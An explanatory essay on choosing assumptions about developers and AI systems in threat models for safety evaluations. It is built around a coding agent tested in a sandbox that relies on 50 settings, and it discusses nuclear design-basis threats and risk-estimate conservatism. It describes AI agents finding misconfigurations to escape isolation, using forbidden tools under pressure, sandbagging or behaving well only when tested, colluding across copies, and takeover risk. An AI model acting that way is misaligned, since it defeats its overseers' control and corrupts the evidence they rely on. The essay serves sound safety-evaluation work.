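# Choosing assumptions about developers and AI systems in threat models for safety evaluation

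## What a threat model assumes about the developer and the AI system

A threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what abilities, and against what defences. In computer security, the threat is usually an outside attacker. Companies that build AI systems, and the people who test those systems, also write threat models in which the AI system itself may be the source of the harm. Such a threat model includes assumptions about what the system can do and whether it would act against the people who run it. It also includes assumptions about the developer, the organisation that builds the system, puts safeguards around it and repairs those safeguards when they fail. The same test result can mean different things under different assumptions, so the choice of assumptions can matter as much to a decision as the test itself.

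### Threat models, safety evaluations and safety cases

Authors use the term "threat modelling" slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how the system could cause harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for defining broad categories of threat, and calls a concrete instance a "risk scenario". One of its threat models is that programmers with no security background could use AI to build attack tools. In a matching risk scenario, a talented developer uses a language model to write ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals.

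In those examples a person does the harm, but *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model in which the threat actor is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task. The agent's goal is to finish its assigned task, and the threat model does not assume that it is malicious. Danger arises when a deadline or a shortage of resources makes a forbidden shortcut the quickest way to finish. The agent's abilities are a set of simulated high-risk tools, and the things to protect are policy adherence, system integrity and the ethical limits of each scenario. Because a bad choice with simulated tools does no real damage, the threat model can omit how well a developer isolates its agents, but a company that gives an agent real tools has to specify this.

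A safety evaluation is a test or analysis that people rely on to decide whether to train an AI system further, use it or release it. Every evaluation assumes some threat model, even if nobody has written it down. One consequence, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), is that automated testing searches a stated threat model efficiently but never finds harms that the model omits. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for a related error, in which people treat a result that is valid for a narrow test setting as evidence of safety in general. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

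A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The paper includes assumptions in the scope, such as how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. If one of these assumptions is false, the reasoning may still be sound, but it doesn't apply to the company's actual system.

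Passing tests is only part of the argument that a system is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in testing. They think much of the work on safety cases for AI relies on the weaker argument that the developer looked for problems at the point of deployment and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the developer looked and what the system could have hidden.

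### The running example

A company has built a coding agent that writes and runs code and corrects its own errors with little supervision. Before its engineers use the agent on the company's own software, the company tests it in an environment that it believes is isolated. The isolation depends on 50 settings all being correct. They control, among other things, which network addresses the agent can reach, which files it can read or change, which passwords and keys are present, and what the activity log records. The agent works through several hundred programming tasks, and the log shows no action that the tasks did not call for. The company must now decide whether to allow internal use, which would give the agent access to live code and some of the company's working systems.

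Companies face this decision routinely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the tests themselves, and outsiders see little of this use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's risk assessment to internal deployment in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. The assumption that a model is isolated can also fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal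 tests of its cyber abilities. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and tighter limits on what its research systems can connect to and do.

A company that buys its agent from someone else has a harder version of the same problem, because it has to make assumptions about a second organisation as well as itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics firm that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that operate alongside people. The firm would benefit from a safety case for the model, but they found that frontier developers do not currently supply one. In the running example, the same company builds and uses the agent, so the assumptions about the developer cover only one organisation.

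### The developer's side

"The developer is competent" bundles together at least five assumptions, and a company can satisfy some of them without the others.

The first is *understanding*, or whether the people in charge know what the system might do and what the safeguards are for. In the example, someone has to know why the list contains these 50 settings and whether a 51st is missing. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. They think it is now weaker evidence, because developers work under time pressure and AI tools can generate coherent documents about a system that no one has understood. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

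A company may know exactly what all 50 settings should be and still fail in *execution* by entering one of them wrongly. Organisational competence is how reliably an organisation carries out the safety measures it has decided on, and it includes noticing and correcting such errors. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. Training that rewards or penalises this text can make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Delaney and colleagues cite the case of Anthropic, which accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought in at least two separate incidents. One affected Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the error had changed that model's reasoning behaviour.

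A threat model also makes assumptions about *resources*, meaning the staff, time and computing power available for safety work. Two engineers who each check all 50 settings independently will catch more mistakes than one engineer with only an afternoon. Barrett and colleagues name pressure for speed as a cause of reduced scrutiny, so the assumption about resources has to hold during the week of the test. A generous annual budget does not establish that it does.

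*Willingness* concerns whether the company would act on an unwelcome result, for instance by delaying internal use or by repeating the test after finding a wrong setting. The law does not settle this. Delaney and colleagues point out that the main US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to describe and follow their plans for managing risk, but set no minimum standard for the plans.

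The last is *candour*, which everyone outside the test team depends on. Suppose the engineers changed three settings halfway through the test. A report could call the environment isolated and leave out the changes without containing a false sentence. Delaney and colleagues list kinds of evidence and ask developers to explain any they omit, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. The example they recommend following is the assessment of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It stated openly that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because GPT-5 had limited abilities as an agent.

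Skill at building AI is different from all five of these. Mythos Preview, one of the models in the training incidents, belonged to what Delaney and colleagues call a new class of model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, yet the company that built it made the same kind of process error more than once. The two kinds of skill may well go together to some extent, since money and good engineers help with both, but an agent's impressive abilities are poor evidence that its 50 settings are right.

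### The AI system's side

*Capability* is what the system can do. The most important kind for the running example is adversarial capability, or what the system could achieve against its developer's safeguards if it tried. Tests measure this only indirectly. Gekker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test in which a model must find and use a flaw in a piece of code. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may reproduce a remembered solution. If not, the flaw may still be on the internet, where the model can look it up. Without internet access, the test no longer resembles the conditions in which real attackers work. In each case, the developer has to make assumptions to infer the model's capability from its score.

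*Propensity* is how likely the system is to take a harmful or unauthorised action that it is able to take. Sehwag and colleagues designed their tasks to measure it separately from capability. Each task gives the agent two tools, one permitted and one that the instructions warn against. Both do the same job, so the choice between them reflects inclination more than skill. The permitted tool keeps returning errors through no fault of the agent, and the experimenters gradually increase the pressure. Across the 2025 models they tested, propensity was largely independent of general capability, so a weak agent may use forbidden tools more often than a highly capable one.

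*Knowledge of its situation* covers whether the system can tell a test from ordinary use. If it can, it might behave well only during tests, or deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This problem arose in a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue aims of its own. The case relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with even modest awareness would have the means and the incentive to underperform on those tests, so the case assumes the lack of awareness it is meant to demonstrate. The review adds that the case does not address whether the testing pipeline was open to attack. The case therefore also makes an assumption about the developer, although it appears to be only about the model.

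*Coordination between copies* arises because a company rarely runs an agent just once and may run hundreds of sessions in parallel. Sessions that share nothing must each search the environment from the beginning, but if they can leave notes for one another, each can use what the others find. A threat model built around a single agent then understates what the group can do. Bengio and colleagues define collusion as secret cooperation between several actors, including AI agents, towards shared goals.

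Finally, *consistency* is how far behaviour in one set of conditions predicts behaviour in another. Sehwag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful option in 15.8 per cent of cases when the tool's name suggested harm, and in 59.3 per cent when the name was innocuous. The tool's function and the explicit warnings about its consequences stayed the same. Evaluators who test an agent on a few hundred calmly worded tasks may therefore learn little about how it would behave under pressure, such as the night before a product launch.

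Developers do not always state such assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 10 per cent for how well it stated what its assurance processes depend on. The paper recommended that the company state its assumptions about the model's alignment and capacity for deception, including how common sandbagging is and how faithfully the chain of thought reflects the model's reasoning.

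Delaney and colleagues organize much of the same material under means, motive and opportunity. Means corresponds roughly to capability and motive to propensity. Opportunity is what the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards still allow. In the example, that depends largely on whether the company configured its 50 settings correctly.

### What a clean result supports

A clean log is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe agent is less likely than a safe one to produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test the company sees a 10 per cent chance that its agent is unsafe, meaning it would take unauthorised actions in internal use, and that the company is willing to accept a 1 per cent chance. Suppose also that a safe agent always leaves a clean log.

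Take first a careful company and a weak agent. The error rate, written *q*, is the probability that any one setting is wrong. Here it is 1 in 5,000, so the environment contains on average 0.01 errors. The find rate, written *s*, is the probability that the agent finds and uses a given error that exists, and here it is close to zero. The agent also cannot tell that it is in a test. An unsafe agent would nearly always show up in the log, and would leave a clean one perhaps 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the agent is unsafe, given the clean log, is then

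(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. That is inside the company's limit, and the test supports internal use.

Now keep the log and change the assumptions. The error rate is 1 in 50, so the environment contains one error on average. The agent is good at finding errors and often recognises a test. An unsafe agent might now leave a clean log 80 per cent of the time, either because it behaved well while under test or because a wrong logging setting hid what it did. The same calculation gives

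(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. The test has barely moved the company from its starting point of 10 per cent, and on this evidence it should not go ahead. Repairing one side alone might not be enough, since a perfectly configured environment still yields a misleading log if the agent behaves well only when it detects a test.

### Four combinations

Reducing each side to two values gives four combinations. The table describes one way events could go in each.

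| | Weak adversarial capability | Strong adversarial capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent developer** | All 50 settings are right. The agent tries to download a missing software package, the block holds, and the log records the attempt. | All 50 settings are right. The agent looks for a way out and finds a fault in the isolation software that none of the settings controls. |
| **Error-prone developer** | One wrong setting leaves a network connection open. The agent never comes across it, and an engineer discovers the error months later. | One wrong setting leaves a network connection open. The agent finds it during the test and reaches the company's live systems. |

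Both dimensions are matters of degree, and a company may be strict about network rules but careless with passwords. The columns leave out propensity, since they describe what the agent could achieve if it tried. Harm can occur in either column without the agent attempting it. In the lower left cell, for instance, the agent might have used the open connection while looking for documentation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it a mistake when an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, and misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

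An analyst can place a real company and a real agent in the table using either a best estimate of each quantity or a conservative assumption, which is a value deliberately worse than expected. The assumptions are asymmetric when the analyst uses conservative values for the agent and best estimates for the company, or the reverse.

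## Matching the assumptions to the decision

The choice between best estimates and conservative values depends on how the result will be used, so the first step in writing a threat model is to name the decision. Suppose the company in the example is deciding whether its agent may work on live code. The rate at which engineers enter settings wrongly is then an input to the analysis, and a conservative value may be sensible. If the company is instead deciding how many engineers it needs to check the settings, that error rate is what it is trying to find out, and a conservative value would lead it to hire too many.

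### From the decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues describe a four-step chain and apply it to a cybersecurity example. A decision-maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

The chain begins with who will receive the results and whether the results alone will settle the decision. In the example, experts will analyse the results before deciding, and the decision covers only the coming year and the decision-maker's own jurisdiction. Knowing these details saves a good deal of work. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, for instance, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.

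The threat model comes next, and the example restricts it to developers who already work at the infrastructure. This restriction determines the critical capability, which is the one that would help an attacker most. Such a capability might remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work or allow attacks on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and already knows the site, so help with either adds little. For an insider, the critical capability is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code.

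The last step is to set a threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the example, the system crosses it if, in 10 per cent of attempts, it produces code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. Code that basic security products would stop does not count, and evaluators can test against the products that infrastructure operators have to use. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat and leave experts no room to disagree about how to apply them. They would much rather argue about where the threshold lies while designing the test than after seeing the results.

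This threshold is based on the assumption that the defenders' security products are in place and working. A decision-maker may be able to check this for one jurisdiction and one year, but over a longer period it could become false even if the AI system doesn't change.

In the company's decision about internal use, the threat is the agent itself. The critical capability is finding and using a wrong setting, not general programming skill, which the company wants the agent to have. The threshold could be a success rate on errors that testers have planted. If the company later considers selling the agent, it has to start the chain again, because customers would have intentions and systems that the first analysis didn't cover.

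### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a rule about how much to assume an adversary knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, has to stay secret. In 1949 Claude Shannon restated the principle as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

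This rule is much narrower than assuming the worst about everything, because it specifies what the adversary knows but not what the adversary can do. Cryptographers who follow it still assume that the adversary has limited computing power and that the key has not leaked. The rule exists because an organisation with many members cannot expect to keep a method secret for long, and a method is much harder to replace than a key.

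The coding agent may well know about the 50 settings, since the configuration files could be part of the code it works on. The company loses little by assuming that the agent knows them all. Assuming that it can defeat them all is a much stronger assumption, and Kerckhoffs's principle does not support it.

Kerckhoffs assumed a well-informed enemy, but he also assumed that the defenders using the cipher could make mistakes. The last requirement on his list is that the cipher must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules to remember. A safeguard that works only if engineers get 50 settings right would not meet his standard.

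### The design-basis threat

Nuclear security uses a fuller description of the adversary, called a design-basis threat. A responsible authority fixes it in advance, and a defence must withstand the adversary it describes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two, one for sabotage and one for the theft of strategic nuclear material, according to its *Threat Assessment*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) advises governments on how to write a design basis threat. Officials start from a national assessment of credible threats, screen it for adversaries able and motivated to cause unacceptable harm, and group those adversaries into types. They then adjust the types for policy reasons, tailor them to particular facilities and settle the final text.

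Under this guide, officials may not exclude an adversary on the ground that existing security would defeat it. The IAEA calls this rule deliberately conservative and explains that an operator might later remove a security measure if the design basis includes no threat that requires it. Developers of AI systems could easily make the same circular argument. The company might judge its agent harmless because the network is closed, then use that judgment to justify opening the network. The threshold in the cybersecurity example counts on existing security products, so using it beyond the original decision could lead to the same mistake.

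The guide also urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary merely because it seems to lack a motive. For an AI system, that would mean keeping a capable agent in the threat model even if tests find a low propensity for unauthorised actions. The guide limits this pessimism by requiring each adversary type to have a combination of attributes that could realistically occur, so officials should not just combine the most extreme attributes of different adversaries. A threat model that gives an agent the stealth of one model, the persistence of another and the coding skill of a third may describe a system that does not exist.

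Policy considerations then change the assumed capabilities. Caution usually raises them, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them. The IAEA leaflet *Design Basis Threat* gives the aim as protection that is effective "without being overdesigned". The final text is therefore partly a judgement about how much security is worth paying for, and it shouldn't be read as a forecast of the adversary's future capabilities.

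Someone also has to be responsible for adversaries more capable than the design basis. Under the IAEA guidance, the State chooses the level of capability above which the main responsibility passes from the facility's operator to the State, because the operator's resources might not be enough. The State has to include such threats in its contingency plan, and the operator may still have to help.

A company that writes a design basis for its own agent copies only half of this arrangement, because it can state which agent its safeguards should withstand, but no one has undertaken to deal with a more capable one. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do if the agent exceeds the design basis, for example by withdrawing its access to live code. A fixed design basis also becomes outdated. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, notes that rapid technological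 change has intensified threats since the IAEA published its recommendations on physical protection in 2011.

### Conservative and best-estimate analysis of reactors

Reactor engineers face a similar choice when they analyze accidents. They simulate how a plant would respond to a fault, such as a burst pipe, and compare the result with a safety limit. In *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the IAEA lists four ways to do this, which differ in where the analyst makes pessimistic assumptions.

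| Approach | Computer model | Availability of safety systems | Initial and boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| Combined | Best estimate | Conservative | Conservative |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Conservative | Best estimate, with some unfavourable values |
| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

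Early nuclear safety analysts commonly chose the fully conservative approach because its large margins made up for their limited understanding of the physics. It also saved work, since one bad enough case could cover many milder ones. The IAEA now recommends the approach only where scientific knowledge and experimental evidence are limited. It warns that pessimistic inputs can hide important effects, and that pessimism about one parameter may cancel out pessimism about another.

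Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the question it is used to answer. If the company asks whether the agent could get out of the test environment, it is cautious to assume that the agent is very capable. But the same assumption is generous if the company reasons that such an agent would have found any wrong setting, and that a clean log therefore shows all 50 settings are right.

In best estimate plus uncertainty, the analyst uses a realistic model and mostly realistic conditions, quantifies the uncertainty in each and combines the uncertainties statistically. This is justified because the parameters are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The analyst usually remains pessimistic, however, about whether the safety systems will work. A common rule for design-basis accidents is to assume that one component fails in addition to the original fault. The IAEA's list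 of possible original faults includes human mistakes, such as setting control equipment incorrectly. The company could adopt a similar rule by assuming that the most important of its 50 settings is wrong and asking whether anything else would stop the agent.

The IAEA observes that analysts often mix the second and third approaches, using best estimates where they have extensive data and conservative values where data are scarce. The company can defend doing the same. It may have records of thousands of past configuration changes to estimate an error rate from, but almost no evidence of how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test.

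All four approaches examine accidents that the analyst has listed in advance. Probabilistic risk assessment also estimates how likely different accidents are. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, both major investigations recommended wider use of such methods. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the agency to using them more, as a complement to its existing approach. The NRC expected them to help it consider a broader range of hazards, rank those hazards by risk and account for more of the resources available to defend against them.

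One commenter on the draft feared that the NRC would use probabilities to deregulate, and another feared an additional layer of regulation. The NRC replied that it wanted to remove unnecessary conservatism but would also use the analysis to support new requirements where appropriate. It did not intend to replace defence in depth, the practice of relying on several layers of protection. It also pointed out that every approach has gaps in knowledge, and that probabilistic analysis often exposes these gaps rather than creating them. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), the agency had not revised the policy in the 26 years since issuing it.

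### Four uses of an evaluation

A company may need several of these approaches for the same agent, because one agent can be the subject of several decisions.

An argument that a system *cannot* do a particular kind of harm needs an upper bound on the system's capability. Shah and colleagues call this kind of argument an inability safety case and base it on tests of dangerous capabilities with no safeguards in place. If even a pessimistic reading of the results puts the system below the threshold, its exact capability doesn't matter. Most assumptions about the developer are also unnecessary because the argument doesn't rely on the developer's safeguards, but the developer must still have tested the system well. If the pessimistic estimate is above the threshold, the argument fails, but that does not show that the system is dangerous.

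A fixed design basis suits the testing of safeguards because engineers can compare this month's safeguards with last month's against the same adversary, and nobody can weaken the adversary after a bad result. Shah and colleagues describe such tests for misuse by people. They give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a system with looser limits, to compensate for the much greater effort a real attacker might make. They also recommend separating the testers from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. They acknowledge that the resulting safety case has a gap, because current tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but researchers do not yet know how to turn that measurement into a level of overall risk.

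For the company's total risk, the most suitable assumptions about both the developer and the AI system are best estimates with their uncertainty. The total covers many agents and many ways things could go wrong, so a sum of upper bounds would mostly reflect how cautious each analyst was. Gekker and colleagues advise deciding first which kind of risk to measure. Absolute risk is the direct risk from the system. Marginal risk is the increase over what other technologies and available information already make possible. Residual risk, as they define it, is the increase that remains if nothing bypasses the safeguards. This definition would poorly suit the company's total, because one of the main things the total has to include is the possibility that the agent bypasses a safeguard.

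Research priorities depend on comparisons, so best estimates are again the right starting point. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), a critique of how US agencies assessed cancer risks, shows how uneven caution can reverse a ranking. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators control the less dangerous substance more strictly. A company that exaggerates the danger from its agent much more than the danger from its own errors could likewise spend its safety budget on studying the agent when it should have been checking settings.

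Research also takes time, so the best estimate should be of the risks that will exist when the work is finished. Shah and colleagues go somewhat further by planning for powerful AI by 2030, which they find plausible, though they are highly uncertain about the date. But they limit how capable a system they plan for by assuming that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to inputs such as computing power, and by deferring work on systems beyond the next several increases in scale.

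### How caution accumulates

A single conservative assumption is easy to interpret, but a risk estimate often multiplies several uncertain factors, and an analyst who is cautious about each one ends up far more cautious overall than intended. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, a risk is the product of five independent factors. If the analyst doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

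The effect can also be worked out in percentiles. Suppose that a risk is the product of *k* independent factors and that each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Let all the logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is then 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so setting every factor at its 95th percentile puts the product 1.645*k*σ above its median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √*k* × σ, because independent high and low values partly offset each other. The product is therefore

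1.645*k*σ / (√*k* × σ) = 1.645√*k*

standard deviations above its median. Its percentile is Φ(1.645√*k*), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The spread σ cancels out, so the percentile depends only on the number of factors. The table also shows the size of the effect when each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median.

| Number of factors | Percentile of the product when each factor is at its 95th | That product, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile of the product, as a multiple of the median | Percentile at which to set each factor to reach the true 95th |
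|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 3 | 3 | 95th |
| 2 | 99.0 | 9 | 4.7 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8 | 27 | 6.7 | 83rd |
| 4 | 99.95 | 81 | 9 | 79th |

Suppose the company estimates the chance of a serious incident in the first year of internal use by multiplying four probabilities: that the settings contain an error that matters (illustrative median 0.20), that the agent finds and uses it (0.10), that staff fail to stop the agent in time (0.20) and that serious damage follows (0.15). The medians multiply to 0.06 per cent. The 95th percentiles are three times as large, at 0.60, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.45, and multiply to about 4.9 per cent, but the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 0.5 per cent. If the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent, using the 4.9 per cent figure would lead it to rule out internal use that meets its requirement.

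That result depends on the factors being independent, which is doubtful here. A team in a hurry probably enters more settings wrongly and is also slower to notice trouble. If the logarithms of each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the 4.9 per cent figure would be at about the 98th percentile, and the true 95th percentile would rise to about 1.9 per cent, putting the company over its limit again. Choosing a cautious value for every factor exaggerates the risk, but assuming independence without checking can understate it by enough to change the decision.

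### Whether to use a bound at all

Nichols and Zeckhauser also object that a conservative estimate mixes a scientific question (how large the risk is) with a political one (how much risk to accept), and hides the political choice in technical assumptions. They recommend reporting the possible values with the probability of each, and basing most decisions on the expected value, the average weighted by those probabilities. If a chemical has a 90 per cent chance of causing 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of causing 1 per 10,000, its expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the conservative figure but almost twice the most likely one. A best estimate reported without its uncertainty can therefore be too low for this kind of decision.

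Their best example is a choice between two chemicals. One causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The other has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000. Judged by its worst case, the second looks ten times as dangerous as the first, but its expected risk is only 1 in 20,000, so choosing the first to be safe doubles the expected risk of cancer.

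Some defenders of conservative estimates reply that people dislike risk, especially the risk of a catastrophe. Nichols and Zeckhauser answer that a homeowner who dislikes risk buys fire insurance without pretending that a fire is certain. People who especially want to avoid a harm should give it more weight in the decision, without changing their estimate of its probability. They add that most environmental carcinogens cause scattered cases rather than catastrophes. Harm from AI systems could be much more concentrated, so the dispute over catastrophes matters more there, but the advice to change the weight and not the probability still applies.

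Later events partly supported them. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that proposed re-evaluations of substances such as arsenic and dioxin had lowered the risk figures, generally by a factor of about 10, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1988 to rewrite its guidelines. But the substances chosen for re-evaluation may not have been typical. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed that risk experts are generally overcautious.

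A more practical argument for a bound is that it is easier to defend than an estimate. Two reviewers who put the agent's chance of finding an error at 10 per cent and 20 per cent can both accept 30 per cent as a ceiling. To defend the figure of 0.5 per cent, the company would have to persuade them that it has the right distribution for each factor and that the factors are independent. It may have almost no data on how the factors vary together, but the bound doesn't require any. In the lognormal calculation, the product of the 95th percentiles never falls below the true 95th percentile, however the factors are correlated.

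A bound may also be the only honest option when nobody knows which assumption is right. A US National Research Council committee considered this situation in 1983. According to the National Academies, the committee made no general recommendation but noted that the most conservative assumptions may be appropriate when science offers no basis for choosing.

Another reason to be careful about applying the argument from cancer regulation to AI systems is that an agent trying to get past safeguards would look for the weakest one, whereas a chemical does not search for the person it would harm most. Bad values may therefore occur together more often than chance would suggest. This supports a pessimistic assumption about which existing errors the agent finds, but it is no reason to exaggerate how many errors the engineers made.

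The company can start with the bound and turn to an estimate only if the bound is not enough to decide. Its first bound, 4.9 per cent, is over the 1 per cent limit, but before refusing internal use the company can look for the factor that would be easiest to improve. Suppose it had assumed that staff would fail to stop the agent 60 per cent of the time, and drills then provide good evidence that they would fail at most 10 per cent of the time. The bound falls to about 0.8 per cent, and the company can approve internal use without determining how the four factors are correlated.

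## Setting the assumptions about the developer

The first of the four probabilities in the company's estimate is the chance that the settings contain an error that matters, which depends on the company and not on the agent. The figure of 0.20 was only an illustration. To replace it with one a reviewer would accept, the company needs a developer profile, which describes how it works under the conditions of this test. The profile covers the five assumptions about the developer: understanding, execution, resources, willingness and candour. Only execution converts easily into a number, but the other four affect which number is reasonable and how long it stays accurate.

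### Four regimes

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris describes four regimes in which a developer might be working. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the risks of AI systems.

Shlegeris defines the *safety-case regime* by a level of risk. The developer wants the chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment to be less than 1 per cent, and less than 5 per cent if a system tries hard to get past the safeguards. If a system escapes only when it tries, the overall chance is the chance of an attempt multiplied by at most 5 per cent, so it stays below 1 per cent as long as an attempt is less than 20 per cent likely. A developer that puts the chance of an attempt at 50 per cent has to bring the second figure below 2 per cent. Shlegeris finds this level of caution useful to think about, but expects competition will probably prevent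 developers from reaching it.

A *rushed reasonable developer* cares about the risk but is too hurried to install safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution. A *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at installing safeguards and unwilling to put much effort into them. In an *existential war*, the developer would consider defeat by its enemy as bad as a takeover by AI systems, and it would accept much more risk than in peacetime.

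These regimes are a good place to start, but the unreasonable developer combines two faults that can occur separately. One company may badly want its 50 settings to be right and still get some wrong, while another may have excellent engineers but managers who don't care. Better tools would help the first company but do little for the second.

Shlegeris develops the unreasonable case in more detail. In it, ten people inside an AI company worry about catastrophic risk from misalignment, while the company as a whole only pays lip service to it. The ten can install safeguards as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate the group than to fire its members. Their safeguards therefore have to use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3 per cent of its computing power. The safeguards must also make almost no work for anyone else, or the company will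 remove them.

Several people who replied to the essay thought this was too optimistic. The 3 per cent figure came from a commenter who had argued for it in conversation with Shlegeris. Ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1 per cent of the computing power if it were shared equally, but this commenter expected them to get more by proposing things that other teams would also want, such as monitoring internal use. A critic started from the same 1 per cent and reduced it to perhaps 0.3 per cent, expecting the company to consider the ten people's work less useful than other research. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because even the critic thought 0.3 per cent was enough for useful safety work.

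The objection about workload is more serious. The same critic, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost no useful safeguard leaves everyone else's work unaffected, because production systems are complicated and any change might break something. Shlegeris replied that the ten would mostly work on internal deployments and that Google's systems are unusually complicated. The critic allowed a partial exception for reviewing internal systems' actions afterwards. Others said that the ten might not get the information they need, since it flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people.

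If the company in the running example fits this profile, its threat model should include a weekly review of the agent's logs but not a rule that a second engineer must approve every setting. The rule would slow down other people's work, so it might not last until the next deadline.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom Shlegeris credits with helping to develop these ideas, later put a similar range of cases on a scale. Under his Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to install safeguards. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement slows AI development. He tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. These are one person's judgements, with no record to check them against, but they show how much the estimated risk can depend on assumptions about effort. Most of the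 difference is outside any single developer's control, so a company can't claim the lower figure by being careful on its own.

### Why the safety-case profile needs the most evidence

A company that places itself in the safety-case regime makes a strong claim about what it can show. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent chance that its agent is unsafe, as in the earlier calculation. To lower that to 1 per cent, it needs a test that an unsafe agent would pass no more than about 9 per cent of the time, and to lower it to 0.25 per cent, no more than about 2 per cent of the time. Current methods probably cannot provide evidence this strong for a highly capable system that may recognise tests.

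The claim would be even harder to support for very powerful systems. The developer would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the best state hackers. If it used earlier AI systems to speed up the safety work, it would also need evidence that those systems had not sabotaged it. All this could take years, and a company that paused alone to do it might fall behind its competitors. Managers who believe they are more careful than those competitors would then have a reason to continue without the safety case.

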